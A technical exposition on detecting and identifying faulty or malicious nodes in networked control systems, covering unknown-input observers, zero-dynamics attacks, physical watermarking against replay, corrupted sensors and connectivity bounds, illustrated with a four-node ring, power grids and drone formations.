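| Position | Positions | Yes |
| Position | Velocities | No, CB = 0 |
| Velocity | Positions | No, CB = 0 |
| Velocity | Velocities | No, there is an invariant zero at 0 |
| Velocity | Both | Yes |

The positive results require only that the graph is connected. This is enough for the second condition because, if the measured nodes stay at zero, the springs and friction bring the rest of a connected network to rest, so every hidden motion dies out. In the ring, node 3's value shrank to a third at each step for the same reason.

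The third row is most similar to node 3 in the ring. A force disturbs the velocity, but the observer receives only position measurements, where the effect appears later. In continuous time, differentiating the measurements again is equivalent to waiting another step, but it amplifies noise.

In the fourth row, the rank condition holds but the UIO does not exist. Moving every node by the same distance leaves the spring lengths unchanged and the velocities at zero. This shift does not show up in velocity readings, and it does not decay. In continuous time, a zero is stable only if its real part is negative, so the resulting zero at 0 rules out the UIO.

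Under a second rule, in which nodes also respond to differences in velocity, UIOs exist for both kinds of fault if node i measures positions and velocities.

These results also apply to power grids through the swing equation, which describes how a generator speeds up or slows down when its mechanical power input differs from its electrical power output. The linearised equation has the same form as the first consensus rule, with phase in place of position and frequency in place of velocity, plus a known power input. An unexpected change in power, such as the fault caused by the Florida turbine's closing valves, enters through the frequency. According to the last row of the table, a monitoring node needs both the phase and the frequency of each neighbour.

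Shames and colleagues tested the bank on a simulated grid with nine buses, the connection points that serve as nodes. A fault began at bus 6 after two seconds, and bus 7 monitored buses 5, 6 and 8 with noisy measurements. They report success because the residual for bus 6 became larger than the others. Under their rule, that residual should have stayed small, since a fault at bus 6 does not affect the observer that produces it. Perhaps they mislabelled the curves or plotted another quantity, but the example as reported does not support the rule.

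*Toward Cyber-Secure and Resilient Networked Control Systems* (Teixeira, 2014) simulated the scheme on a standard test grid with 118 buses, in which bus 19 monitored buses 15, 18, 20 and 34. When an oscillating fault began at bus 15 after 20 seconds, the residual for bus 15 remained at zero and the other three grew. The inertia and damping coefficients were chosen at random because the test grid's data files did not include them, so the simulation confirms the logic of the scheme but provides little evidence of its accuracy on a real grid.

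Teixeira points out that a node using this scheme can identify only misbehaving neighbours. If all its residuals exceed their thresholds, some other node is misbehaving, but the node cannot determine which one. In the ring, elimination identified node 3 only because the bank also included an observer for node 1 itself, and no other node was left.

The basic version also requires a lot of computation. Each observer contains a model of the whole network, with 236 states for the 118-bus grid, and there are twice as many observers as edges. But not every node has to monitor its neighbours. It is enough that every node, including the observing ones, has at least one neighbour that is an observing node. In the ring, nodes 1 and 2 suffice because node 1 covers nodes 2 and 4, and node 2 covers nodes 1 and 3. Nodes 1 and 3 would not suffice, as both cover only nodes 2 and 4.

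Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network, but approximate algorithms exist. Teixeira notes that the requirement also usefully ensures that every observing node is monitored by another observing node. If measurements use more resources than computation, the designer can instead minimise the total number of neighbours that the observing nodes must measure.

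### Faulty links

A bank can also include observers for links. Suppose node i neighbours both j and k, and the link between j and k corrupts the values they exchange. Since the model places a link's error at the receiving node, node i needs a UIO that is insensitive to two unknown inputs, one at j and one at k. Teixeira proves that such a UIO exists in a connected network. For a link that ends at node i itself, a UIO exists if only one direction can fail. If both directions may be faulty, there is no UIO, because the errors corrupt node i's own measurements as well as its neighbour's behaviour.

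In the 118-bus simulation, bus 15 monitored its own lines for faults that changed their electrical properties rather than the values sent along them. When the line to bus 33 went out of service after five seconds, only the residual for that line stayed at zero.

A node can also check a link without a model of the whole network if its neighbour sends more information. George, Elwin and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Fault Detection and Accommodation in Dynamic Average Consensus*, study nodes that track the average of changing signals. Normally each node sends one variable. If it also sends the internal signal that drives that variable, the receiver can check one against the other using only the neighbour's update rule. The UIO treats the rate of change of the link's error as the unknown input and estimates the error, so the receiver can subtract it. The design allows errors of any size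 but assumes that the same error is added to both variables, which suits a constant offset in a receiver better than an attacker who can alter the two values separately.

### Vehicle formations and attacked actuators

*Distributed Unknown-Input-Observers for Cyber Attack Detection and Isolation in Formation Flying UAVs* (Negash, Kim and Choi, 2017) applies the generalised scheme to six simulated drones flying in a hexagon. An attack pushed drone 2 out of position between 0.5 and 4 seconds, which also disturbed the others because they steer by relative position. On drone 1, the residual insensitive to drone 2 stayed at zero while the rest grew. The existence proof is incomplete because it adds the ranks of two blocks of the test matrix, which is valid only if the fault's column is independent of the others, and the paper does not show that it is. Teixeira proves the corresponding step for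 his networks.

In another run, drone 2 flew correctly but broadcast its position with a false offset. The other five drones formed up around the false position, which left drone 2 out of place. The bank on drone 1 again identified drone 2 as faulty. On drone 2's own bank, all its neighbours would appear to misbehave, because the bank compares correct internal measurements with the motion of neighbours responding to false data. When a node's bank flags all its neighbours, the fault is therefore probably in the node's own transmitter.

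Once the drones have identified the compromised drone, they remove it from the communication graph and recalculate their control rule. The five remaining drones kept the formation with one corner missing. This works only if at most one drone is compromised and the graph stays connected after the loss of any one node.

Actuators are often difficult to handle because they outnumber the independent measurements. In *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation, Attack Isolation, and Control*, Yang, Murguia and colleagues give an example with three actuators and two measurements. No UIO can treat all three actuator inputs as unknown, but one exists for each single actuator and each pair, giving a bank of six. The algorithm compares the observers' state estimates instead of testing residuals.

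Suppose an attacker controls actuator 1. The observer that ignores actuator 1 and the two that ignore actuator 1 and one other all converge to the true state, so their estimates agree. The observer that ignores only actuator 2 gives a wrong estimate, which disagrees with that of the observer that ignores actuators 1 and 2. The algorithm picks the estimate with the smallest disagreement, uses it to reconstruct the attack, and switches off the affected actuators. In the simulation, this stabilized an unstable system. The method tolerates attacks of any magnitude, provided that the attacker controls fewer than half of the actuators and always the same ones.

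Ships often have more thrusters than they need, so different thrusters can produce the same force and a fault in one can look like a fault in another. In *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation*, Cristofaro and Johansen (2013) combine UIOs with the fixed residual directions of Beard's filter. Their bank can identify up to k_0 − 1 simultaneous faults if the effects of any k_0 thrusters are always independent. It needs one observer for each choice of k_0 thrusters. With four thrusters and k_0 = 3, four observers can identify up to two simultaneous faults.

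Spare thrusters can also help with diagnosis. Because the controller can produce the same total force in several ways, it can temporarily make selected groups of thrusters act together without changing the ship's motion. This helps distinguish a fault that affects a whole group, such as a failure in a shared auxiliary system, from other faults with similar effects.

### Observers that estimate the state together

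In all these schemes, each observer must satisfy the existence conditions with its own measurements. In the first distributed UIOs, several nodes exchange estimates so that each can reconstruct the whole state. These designs still required every node to satisfy the rank condition, so a single node that failed it could make the design impossible.

Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025. Nodes that meet the rank condition run a nearly standard UIO. Any other node estimates only the part of the state that its unknown inputs do not affect, and takes the rest from its neighbours. In a simulation with six states and four nodes, two nodes failed the condition completely, with CB = 0. One of them had a single measurement and two unknown inputs. The estimates at all four nodes still converged to the true state.

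*Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rank condition at each node with a joint condition. Each node has a subspace of directions that it cannot estimate alone, and the only vector common to all these subspaces must be zero. Any direction that one node cannot estimate is therefore at least partly visible to another.

An ordinary UIO works for unknown inputs of any size, but in continuous time the relaxed designs need a known bound on the unknown inputs of every node that relies on its neighbours in this way. Such a node adds a correction that switches sign with its disagreement with its neighbours, and the correction must be large enough to outweigh the largest possible input. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker exceeds the bound. The nodes' communication graph must also be connected. In discrete time, the 2026 design no longer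 guarantees that the error goes to zero. The remaining error depends on the size of the state and shrinks as the nodes exchange estimates more times between steps.

These papers also restrict the unknown input in a way that matters for fault diagnosis. It is typically a command that some nodes know and others do not. In the 2025 simulation, at least two of the four nodes knew each input. The designs are therefore well suited to a problem with the earlier observers, in which an operator's command looked like a fault to any node that had not received it.

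A fault, by contrast, is unknown to every node, so its direction lies in every node's subspace. The 2026 joint condition therefore cannot hold if the fault is one of the inputs to ignore. The 2025 design can still work if some node meets the standard conditions. In a continuous-time version of the ring, for example, node 2 measures node 3 directly, so it can ignore a fault there and share its estimate with node 1.

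Node 1 would then depend on node 2. The convergence proofs assume that every node runs its observer correctly and reports its true estimate. If the nodes exchanging estimates are also the suspects, a misbehaving node can corrupt the others' estimates as well as its own state.

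## Misbehaviour that no monitor can detect or identify

The observers described so far compute their residuals from measurements. If a set of misbehaving nodes produces exactly the same measurements as a healthy network would, no such observer can detect the misbehaviour.

### Two nodes that cancel a third

Suppose node 3 in the ring starts at 1 and the other nodes start at 0. The nominal rule takes every node to the average, 1/4. Nodes 2 and 4 collude by leaving node 3's value out of their updates, which the model represents by adding the input −x_3(t)/3 to each of their updates.

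| Step | Node 3 | Input at node 2 and at node 4 | Nodes 2 and 4 | Nodes 2 and 4 if all follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −1/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/9 | −1/27 | 0 | 2/9 |
| later | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | 0 | tends to 1/4 |

Node 1 reads zero at every step. It would get the same readings from a healthy ring in which every node started at 0, so it cannot detect the misbehaviour. Node 3 follows its rule throughout, and its value shrinks to a third at each step. The inputs add up to −1, which cancels the ring's initial sum, so the final average is 0.

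The pair can do the same from any starting point without knowing node 3's value. If each subtracts θ/3 at the first step, θ/9 at the next and so on, node 1 receives the same readings as it would in a healthy ring where node 3 had started θ lower. The final average falls by θ/4. To calculate these inputs, the pair need only the weight that node 3 gives itself and the weight they give node 3.

Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a cruder way to shift a consensus value, in which a misbehaving node changes its own starting value and then follows the rule. An observer can't detect this either, unless it knows which starting values are plausible. The cancelling pair does no more damage to the average than a false starting value could, but it also hides the value of a healthy node.

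The run in the table could occur without collusion. If node 3's transmitter breaks and sends 0 regardless of its state, nodes 2 and 4 compute the values shown. The fault goes undetected only because the other nodes hold 0. If they held anything else, the value node 3 sends should respond to theirs, and node 1 would detect that it did not.

### Zero dynamics

Write y(x_0, u) for the whole sequence of measurements that the observer receives when the network starts at x_0 and the misbehaving nodes add u. An undetectable input u_K, as defined earlier, gives the same measurements as some healthy run:

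```
y(x_1, u_K) = y(x_2, 0)
```

The network is linear, so the measurements from a difference of two runs are the difference of their measurements. Subtracting the right side gives

```
y(x_1 − x_2, u_K) = 0
```

With initial state x_1 − x_2, the input u_K keeps the measured output at zero. The zero dynamics of the network for the set K are the nonzero state trajectories that keep the output at zero, together with the inputs that produce them. In the ring, the zero dynamics for nodes 2 and 4 consist of node 3's decaying value and the inputs that cancel its effect.

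An unidentifiable input gives the same measurements as some input from a rival set, so the same subtraction applies:

```
y(x_1, u_K1) = y(x_2, u_K2)
y(x_1 − x_2, u_K1, −u_K2) = 0
```

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that node j can identify every input from a candidate set K_1 if and only if, for every other candidate set K_2, the system with inputs from both K_1 and K_2 has no zero dynamics.

In the ring, even one misbehaving node can be unidentifiable. Nodes 2 and 4 have joint zero dynamics, so the calculation above says that some input at node 2 looks like an input at node 4. Here are the two explanations, with nodes 1, 2 and 4 starting at 0 in both:

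- Node 3 started at 9, and node 2 is subtracting 3, 1, 1/3 and so on.
- Node 3 started at 0, and node 4 is adding 3, 1, 1/3 and so on.

In both cases, the readings of nodes 1, 2 and 4 are (0, 0, 3) at step 1 and (1, 0, 2) at step 2, and the two cases also give identical readings at every later step. Node 1 can detect a fault, because the readings of nodes 2 and 4 imply different values for node 3. It cannot identify which of the two is misbehaving, so the correct average might be 2.25 or 0.

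The bank of observers could identify any single misbehaving node once the initial estimation error had decayed. It misses this input because the input decays at the same rate as that error.

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some set of k misbehaving components is unidentifiable if and only if some set of at most 2k components is undetectable. This is because an unidentifiable input corresponds to an undetectable input from two sets of components combined. Identification therefore needs about twice as much redundancy as detection. The number of misbehaving components that can be detected or identified depends on the connectivity of the graph.

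### The pencil test

Finding zero dynamics does not require a search through all possible inputs. It is enough to look for invariant zeros, which appeared in the existence conditions for unknown-input observers. Putting x(t) = z^t x_0 and u(t) = z^t g into the model gives two equations:

```
(zI − A) x_0 − B_K g = 0
C_j x_0 = 0
```

A number z is an invariant zero if these equations have a solution with x_0 ≠ 0. For K = {2, 4}, the ring has an invariant zero at 1/3, with x_0 = (0, 0, 1, 0) and g = (−1/3, −1/3). This solution gives the run in the table.

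Such a solution exists when the matrix P(z) has rank below n + |K|, its number of columns. P(z) is the matrix from the earlier rank test with λ, B and C replaced by z, B_K and C_j. It is a matrix pencil, meaning that its entries depend linearly on z. The observer requires full rank only for |z| ≥ 1, because an error that fades does not permanently affect its estimate. Detection requires full rank at every complex z, because undetectable inputs from K exist if and only if the rank is below n + |K| at some z.

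For node 1's measurements of the ring, the ranks are:

| Misbehaving nodes | Columns | Rank of P(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one node | 5 | 5 for every z |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 5 at z = 1/3, otherwise 6 |
| Any other pair | 6 | 6 for every z |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 7 | 6 for every z |

Node 1 can therefore detect any misbehaviour by a single node, and by any pair except its own two neighbours.

The second and fourth rows fail in different ways. For nodes 2 and 4, the rank drops at only one value of z and the system is still left-invertible, so the pair could not deceive an observer that knew the initial state. If node 1 knew that node 3 had started at 1, it would expect to read 1/3 from its neighbours at step 1, and a reading of 0 would reveal the misbehaviour.

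When nodes 2, 3 and 4 misbehave, the rank is too low at every z, so left-invertibility fails. Suppose that all four nodes start at 0 and node 1 knows this. Node 3 can then add any signal while its neighbours cancel that signal, and node 1 still reads zeros.

Left-invertibility is therefore weaker than the absence of invariant zeros, because it rules out deception only when the initial state is known, not from every initial state. Pasqualetti and colleagues give a network with two misbehaving nodes that is left-invertible but has invariant zeros at 0, 2 and −2. The zero at 2 is much worse than the ring's zero at 1/3, because the hidden state and the input that sustains it can double at every step while the observer's measurements stay at zero.

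If all the zeros lie inside the unit circle, the hidden inputs decay, and the misbehaving nodes can shift the final value only by a constant amount. When updates preserve the sum of the values, an input of a given size causes a smaller shift as the number of nodes grows. With the same inputs, two colluders in a network of 400 nodes would move the average a hundredth as far as they can in the ring.

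An observer may know part of the initial state. For example, it may know that a remotely controlled vehicle has zero velocity before it starts, but not know its position. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it imitates a change in the initial state that the observer's information does not rule out. In the ring, the pair imitates a change in node 3's starting value, so an observer could detect the attack if it knew that value, but knowing the starting values of nodes 1, 2 and 4 would not help. The information must come from a source that the attacker cannot alter. Even an observer that knows the whole initial state cannot detect inputs that have no effect on the measurements, such as those that nodes 2, 3 and 4 can produce together.

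Testing one set K is easy, but guaranteeing identification of k misbehaving components requires testing every set of 2k components. With 100 states, 100 measurements and three misbehaving components, there are about 82 billion sets of six to test.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a related measure, the security index, which is the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise to attack a given actuator while keeping the residual at exactly zero. For the five generators in a standard 14-bus test grid, the index ranged from two to six. Computing the index is NP-hard for large systems, and it can change drastically when the grid's parameters change, for example when a section of the grid disconnects.

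### Static, dynamic and active monitors

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three classes of monitor, which differ in what they may use. They assume an omniscient attacker, which knows the system's matrices and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power.

A static monitor checks the measurements at each moment against one another, without using the system's dynamics. The bad-data detectors in power grids work this way. A static monitor cannot detect any input that acts on the state, because the altered state is still a possible state and gives consistent measurements. It can detect false readings only if they do not fit any state. In the ring, node 1's three readings always fit some state, so a static monitor would never raise an alarm. When node 3 jammed at 12, the readings at each step were consistent with some state, and the fault showed only in how they changed between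 steps.

A dynamic monitor uses the system model and the whole history of measurements, as the observers and parity equations do. It fails to detect only inputs that follow the zero dynamics. This condition is much harder for an attacker to meet, since the deception has to be consistent with the system's dynamics at every instant. The paper still constructs undetectable attacks on models of two power grids and a municipal water network.

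An active monitor also adds a test signal of its own that the attacker does not know. One might expect this to help, because an attacker who cannot predict the signal cannot imitate the response to it. The paper proves that it gives no advantage against an omniscient attacker. By linearity, the measurements are a sum of two parts:

```
y(x_0, u_K, w) = y(x_0, u_K, 0) + y(0, 0, w)
```

Here w is the test signal. The second part is the same whether or not any node is misbehaving, so it cancels when an attacked network is compared with a healthy one. An input that is undetectable without the test signal therefore stays undetectable with it, and the attacker can design that input without knowing w.

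In the ring, node 1 might add secret random numbers to its own value as a test signal. Nodes 2 and 4 would average them in as usual, and node 3's response to its neighbours would travel back to node 1. The colluders can leave this process intact and only subtract θ/3, θ/9 and so on from the values they would otherwise have sent. Node 1 then finds the correct response to its test signal but a wrong starting value for node 3.

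### Replayed measurements and watermarks

Engineers nevertheless use secret test signals, which expose one important kind of attack, the replay attack. The attacker records measurements during normal operation and later sends them in place of the current ones while the physical process does something else. In steady state the old measurements are statistically identical to the true ones, and the attacker does not need a model of the system, as Ahmed et al. (2022) point out in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*. An ordinary residual test cannot detect the replay because the recorded measurements are consistent with the system's model.

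Physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009, adds a small random signal to the control command. If an attacker replays recorded measurements, they contain the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

Suppose that node 1 adds a random number φ with variance σ² to its own update at each step. Two steps after a draw, node 2's value contains φ/3. If someone replays an old message from node 2, it contains φ'/3 instead, where φ' is the number drawn at the corresponding step of the recording. This draw alone puts the reading off by (φ' − φ)/3. The error has mean zero and variance 2σ²/9, where the factor of 2 arises because both the old draw and the missing current draw contribute to it. When there is noise, a single reading is weak evidence of a replay, but over many steps the residual's variance is noticeably too large.

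Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, derive the same doubling for a robot arm that a neural network steers from camera images. No equations describe how the images should respond to a command, so a second network learns to predict a compressed description of the next image from the current one and the watermarked command. The detector compares this prediction with the image that arrives. Their formula assumes that the recording comes from similar operating conditions and that the attacker cannot observe the watermark.

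The watermark disturbs the process even when nobody is attacking. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, treat its design as a trade-off between control performance and detection. The watermark also requires a monitor that can act on the process, as *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes, so an observer that only reads measurements cannot use it.

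This is consistent with the result for active monitors, which concerns an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. A replay attacker, who may know nothing about the system, overwrites the true measurements, including their response to the watermark. An attacker with a model of the system can leave that response in place and add only a change consistent with the system's dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack.

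| Attack | Definition | Needs a model? | Does a secret signal added to the commands expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old measurements replace the current ones | No | Yes |
| Zero dynamics | Added inputs have no visible effect beyond that of a different initial state | Yes | No |
| Covert | Inputs alter the process, and false readings remove their effect from the measurements | Yes | No |

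A watermark's practical value depends on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain a model of the system. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (2016) found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches attackers who eavesdrop on the system but not those who also infer its model. Anand and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge as a worst-case benchmark, while noting that real attackers may have partial knowledge or none. A watermark is worth having against an outsider with a recording, but it offers little against insiders such as nodes 2 and 4, who need to know only two weights.

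With a multiplicative watermark, the sender passes each measurement through a secret filter and the receiver applies the inverse. Without an attack the two cancel, so control performance does not suffer. A signal added in transit passes through only the inverse filter and arrives distorted, which makes it possible to detect covert attacks by an outsider who does not know the filter. The watermark does not expose a misbehaving sender, because that node filters its false measurements as it would true ones and they arrive undistorted.

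### Corrupted sensors

A similar limit applies when the nodes follow their rule but some sensors give false readings. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which up to q sensors are corrupted and can report anything, but the set of corrupted sensors stays the same throughout. Assuming a fixed set is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes longer than estimating the state.

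A system is s-sparse observable if, after any s sensors are removed, the remaining measurements still determine the initial state. Without noise, an observer can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

To prove this, suppose that two different initial states could both explain the readings, each with at most q corrupted sensors. At most 2q sensors are corrupted under one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are correct under both, so both states must give them the same readings. If these sensors determine the state, the two states cannot be different. Conversely, if removing some set of 2q sensors makes two states indistinguishable, corrupting half of that set in the first state can produce the same readings as corrupting the other half in the second.

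Recovery is therefore impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted, as Shoukry and Tabuada observe in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013). Three separate meters on one turbine can tolerate one false reading, since each would be enough on its own. A two-out-of-three vote relies on the same principle, but at the Florida plant, with its shared transformer, q was 3.

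Even a monitor that reads every node can detect a false reading and still be unable to identify the sensor responsible. Suppose that a monitor reads all four nodes of the ring and one sensor may be false. If node 1 starts at 1, node 3 at −1 and the others at 0, the effects of nodes 1 and 3 on their neighbours cancel, so nodes 2 and 4 stay at 0. If the sensor on node 3 falsely reports 0 throughout, the monitor receives 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on from node 1 and zeros from the other three. It would receive the same readings if every node were at 0 and the sensor on node 1 were false.

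Ballotta and colleagues credit Fawzi and colleagues with an equivalent test that covers this case. The test requires every nonzero initial state to affect the readings of more than 2q sensors at some time. With q = 1, that means at least three sensors, but the state above affects only two.

The same factor of two appears in identifying misbehaving nodes and in error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages differ in at least three places, a receiver can detect two errors but correct only one. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) interprets the sensor condition in these terms.

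A limit on q is needed even if the false readings are assumed to be simple. If every sensor may have an unknown constant offset, the state of a consensus network is not observable, because an offset of 5 on every sensor produces the same readings as adding 5 to every node's value. Ballotta and colleagues trace this to the eigenvalue 1, which every consensus matrix has. The observer therefore needs to know that most of the offsets are zero.

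*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) covers systems in which up to r actuators and s sensors may be compromised at once. It proves that an observer can recover the state, possibly with a delay, if and only if the system stays strongly observable with any 2r inputs unknown and any 2s sensors removed. A system is strongly observable if its measurements determine the state whatever the unknown inputs are, which means it has no invariant zeros. Once the observer has recovered the state, it can identify the attack by comparing each state update and sensor reading with the model.

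## Network connectivity and the number of nodes that can be identified

Testing every set of 2k nodes for zero dynamics soon becomes impractical, and the result may change with the weights. The communication graph gives a quicker answer. Let c be the connectivity of the network, so that its smallest vertex cut has c nodes. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in linear consensus with broadcast messages, c limits how many misbehaving nodes every well-behaved node can be sure of handling:

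| Task | Largest number of misbehaving nodes | Connectivity needed for k nodes | In the ring (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | c − 1 | k + 1 | 1 |
| Identify, if malicious | (c − 1)/2, rounded down | 2k + 1 | 0 |
| Identify, if faulty | c − 1 | k + 1 | 1 |

The guarantees are generic, meaning they hold for almost all weights on a given graph. They also cover the worst placement of the observer and the misbehaving nodes, so a particular observer may be able to identify more misbehaving nodes than the guaranteed number.

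The two identification rows give guarantees of different strength. An observer can identify k malicious nodes whatever inputs they choose if the connectivity is 2k + 1. With connectivity k + 1, the theorem guarantees only that k faulty nodes can be identified for some inputs. A few special inputs still prevent identification, and the bound assumes that a faulty node won't produce one of them by chance.

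### Why a vertex cut sets the limit

Take a smallest vertex cut and an observer on one side of it. If the nodes on the observer's side come first, then the cut, then the far side, the matrix of weights has the form

```
      | A11  A12   0  |   observer's side
A  =  | A21  A22  A23 |   cut
      |  0   A32  A33 |   far side
```

The two blocks are zero because no message passes directly between the two sides. Suppose all c nodes in the cut misbehave by leaving the far side's values out of their updates, which corresponds to the input −A23 x_far(t). If the cut and the observer's side start at zero, they stay at zero, while the far side evolves as x_far(t+1) = A33 x_far(t). The observer reads zeros throughout, as it would in a healthy network where every node started at zero. A set of c misbehaving nodes can therefore be undetectable, so detection can be guaranteed for at most c − 1 misbehaving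 nodes.

This generalizes the run in which nodes 2 and 4 hid node 3. The argument holds for any weights, so a designer has to add links to the network to overcome the limit, because choosing better weights won't help.

Identifying up to k malicious nodes requires a network connectivity of at least 2k + 1. If the cut has at most 2k nodes, it can be split into two parts of at most k nodes each. Suppose the first part applies its share of the hiding inputs in one run, and the second part applies the negatives of its share in another. With suitably different initial states, the two runs give the observer the same readings, so it cannot tell which part is misbehaving.

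Faulty nodes do not coordinate, but the observer still has to consider every set of nodes that might be faulty. If any c nodes might be faulty, one of those sets is the whole cut. Whatever a faulty node on the far side does, faults in the cut alone could have produced the same messages, so the observer cannot identify any fault on the far side. This is why nodes 2 and 4 could imitate the jam at node 3. If at most c − 1 nodes can be faulty, at least one node in the cut is working, which rules out this explanation.

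A complete graph, in which every node reads every other, has no vertex cut, so the argument does not apply to it. An observer in such a graph knows x(t) and x(t+1) in full and can calculate every input as x(t+1) − Ax(t). Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that the observer can identify up to n − 1 misbehaving nodes, that is, all the others.

### Why enough disjoint paths are sufficient

Sundaram and Hadjicostis proved in 2008 that a connectivity of 2k + 1 is also enough. Their method, which Pirani and colleagues set out, resembles parity equations. The observer stacks its readings over several steps into one vector Y, which satisfies

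```
Y = O x(0) + M_K U_K
```

O is the matrix used for parity equations, U_K contains the inputs of the misbehaving set K at every step, and M_K describes how those inputs affect the readings. The observer checks, for each set of at most k nodes, whether some initial state and some inputs from that set satisfy the equation.

Two sets of at most k misbehaving nodes might both fit the readings, but with different initial states. As with unidentifiable inputs, subtracting one explanation from the other then gives zero dynamics for at most 2k nodes. So if no set of 2k nodes has zero dynamics, every explanation that fits the readings gives the true initial state. The observer needs at most n steps to find that state.

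It remains to show that high connectivity rules out zero dynamics. In outline, when there are fewer than c misbehaving nodes, each has its own path to the nodes that the observer reads, and these paths share no nodes. If the weights along these paths are one and all other weights are zero, each input travels down its own path and arrives unmixed after a fixed delay, so the observer can recover it. The inputs can be recovered for almost all choices of weights if a certain polynomial in the weights is not identically zero, and one choice that works is enough to show this.

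Every well-behaved node also needs a path to the observer that avoids the misbehaving nodes, or they could hide its state. Such a path exists because removing fewer than c nodes leaves the graph connected. In the ring, every path from node 3 to node 1 passes through node 2 or node 4, so together they can deceive node 1.

Pasqualetti and colleagues reach the same bound geometrically, through the subspaces that describe which states and inputs an observer can separate. Whereas the 2008 work gave one strategy that malicious nodes could follow in a poorly connected network, they characterise all such strategies. They also address whether results that hold for almost all weights apply to consensus networks. The weights in a consensus network are nonnegative and sum to one in each row, so they form a set of measure zero among all possible weights, and a property that holds for almost all weights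 could still fail for every consensus network.

To extend the generic result to consensus weights, they take a nonnegative network without zero dynamics and rescale it. Its matrix A has an eigenvector v with only positive entries and eigenvalue r. If D is the diagonal matrix with v on its diagonal, the rows of D⁻¹AD/r sum to one. The rescaling changes the units of each node's value and the speed of the whole network, and neither change can create zero dynamics. The rescaled network is therefore a consensus network without zero dynamics, and one such example is enough to extend the result.

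The theorem of Sundaram and Hadjicostis also applies to a single observer, which can recover every initial value despite k malicious nodes if and only if at least 2k + 1 nodes would have to be removed to separate it from any node that it does not read directly. Pirani and colleagues give an example with six nodes, in which node 4 adds −8 to its first update and −12 to its second. Node 1 reads nodes 2, 3 and 4 and has three disjoint paths to each of nodes 5 and 6. It identifies node 4 and recovers all six initial values from three sets of readings. Node 6 cannot do so, because nodes 4 and 5 separate it from node 2. Its readings are equally consistent with node 5 misbehaving and the nodes having different initial values.

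### One misbehaving node in the ring

The ring's connectivity of 2 allows node 1 to identify one faulty node but not one malicious node. Two tests show where the difference lies. Node 1 can estimate node 3's value from node 2's readings and check whether successive estimates follow node 3's rule. This is the parity equation from earlier, and r_2 denotes its result. The same test with node 4's readings gives r_4. Substituting the update rules gives

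```
r_2(t) = u_3(t) + 3 u_2(t+1) − u_2(t)
r_4(t) = u_3(t) + 3 u_4(t+1) − u_4(t)
```

where u_i is the input at node i. Node 1 can also subtract one estimate of node 3's value from the other, which gives 3u_2(t) − 3u_4(t).

| Misbehaviour | r_2 | r_4 | Difference between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 adds 0.3 at every step | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 at every step |
| Node 2 adds 0.3, 0.1, 0.033, … | 0 | 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, … |
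| Node 4 adds −0.3, −0.1, −0.033, … | 0 | 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, … |

If at most one node is misbehaving, the constant bias in the first row identifies node 2. A fault at node 4 would leave r_2 at zero, and a fault at node 3 would affect both tests equally.

The second and third rows are an ambiguous pair of the kind described earlier. Node 3 starts 0.9 higher in the third row, but node 1's readings are identical in both. Node 1 detects misbehaviour because the two estimates disagree. The inputs add up to 0.45 if node 2 is misbehaving and −0.45 if node 4 is, so the consensus value is 0.45/4 = 0.1125 too high in the first case and too low by the same amount in the second. The network settles exactly halfway between the two possible correct averages, which are 0.225 apart, so node 1 cannot tell which way to correct the result.

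A misbehaving node in the ring cannot be identified only if its input shrinks to exactly a third of its previous value at each step, so the ring allows at most one faulty node and no malicious nodes to be identified.

If node 2 is misbehaving, node 4 can identify it because node 4 reads both of node 2's neighbours. But node 1 cannot rely on node 4's report, because a malicious node 4 would send the same report about a healthy node 2.

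### The Complete Identification algorithm

Pasqualetti and colleagues turn the bounds into a procedure called Complete Identification. Each well-behaved node runs it separately, using only its own measurements, and needs to know the whole matrix A and an upper limit k on the number of misbehaving nodes. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every group of k + 1 nodes, leaving out the observer.
2. For each member of each group, build a residual generator that responds to that member's input and ignores the inputs of the other k.
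3. Run all the generators as the network updates. They can be designed so that the effect of the unknown initial state disappears after a finite number of steps.
4. Clear a node if its residual in some group goes to zero. The nodes that are never cleared are the misbehaving ones.

Each group has one more member than the maximum number of misbehaving nodes, so a well-behaved node can be grouped with all of them. The well-behaved node's generator for that group is unaffected by the misbehaving nodes' inputs, so its output goes to zero.

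In the ring with k = 1, node 1 needs three groups: {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. For {2, 4}, the tests r_2 and r_4 can serve as the generators for nodes 2 and 4. If node 2 adds a constant 0.3, r_2 stays at 0.6 and r_4 is zero, so the procedure clears only node 4. If node 2 instead adds an input that falls to a third of its previous value at each step, both residuals are zero and the procedure clears both nodes, even though node 2 is misbehaving. The procedure therefore requires a connectivity of 2k + 1 when nodes may be malicious.

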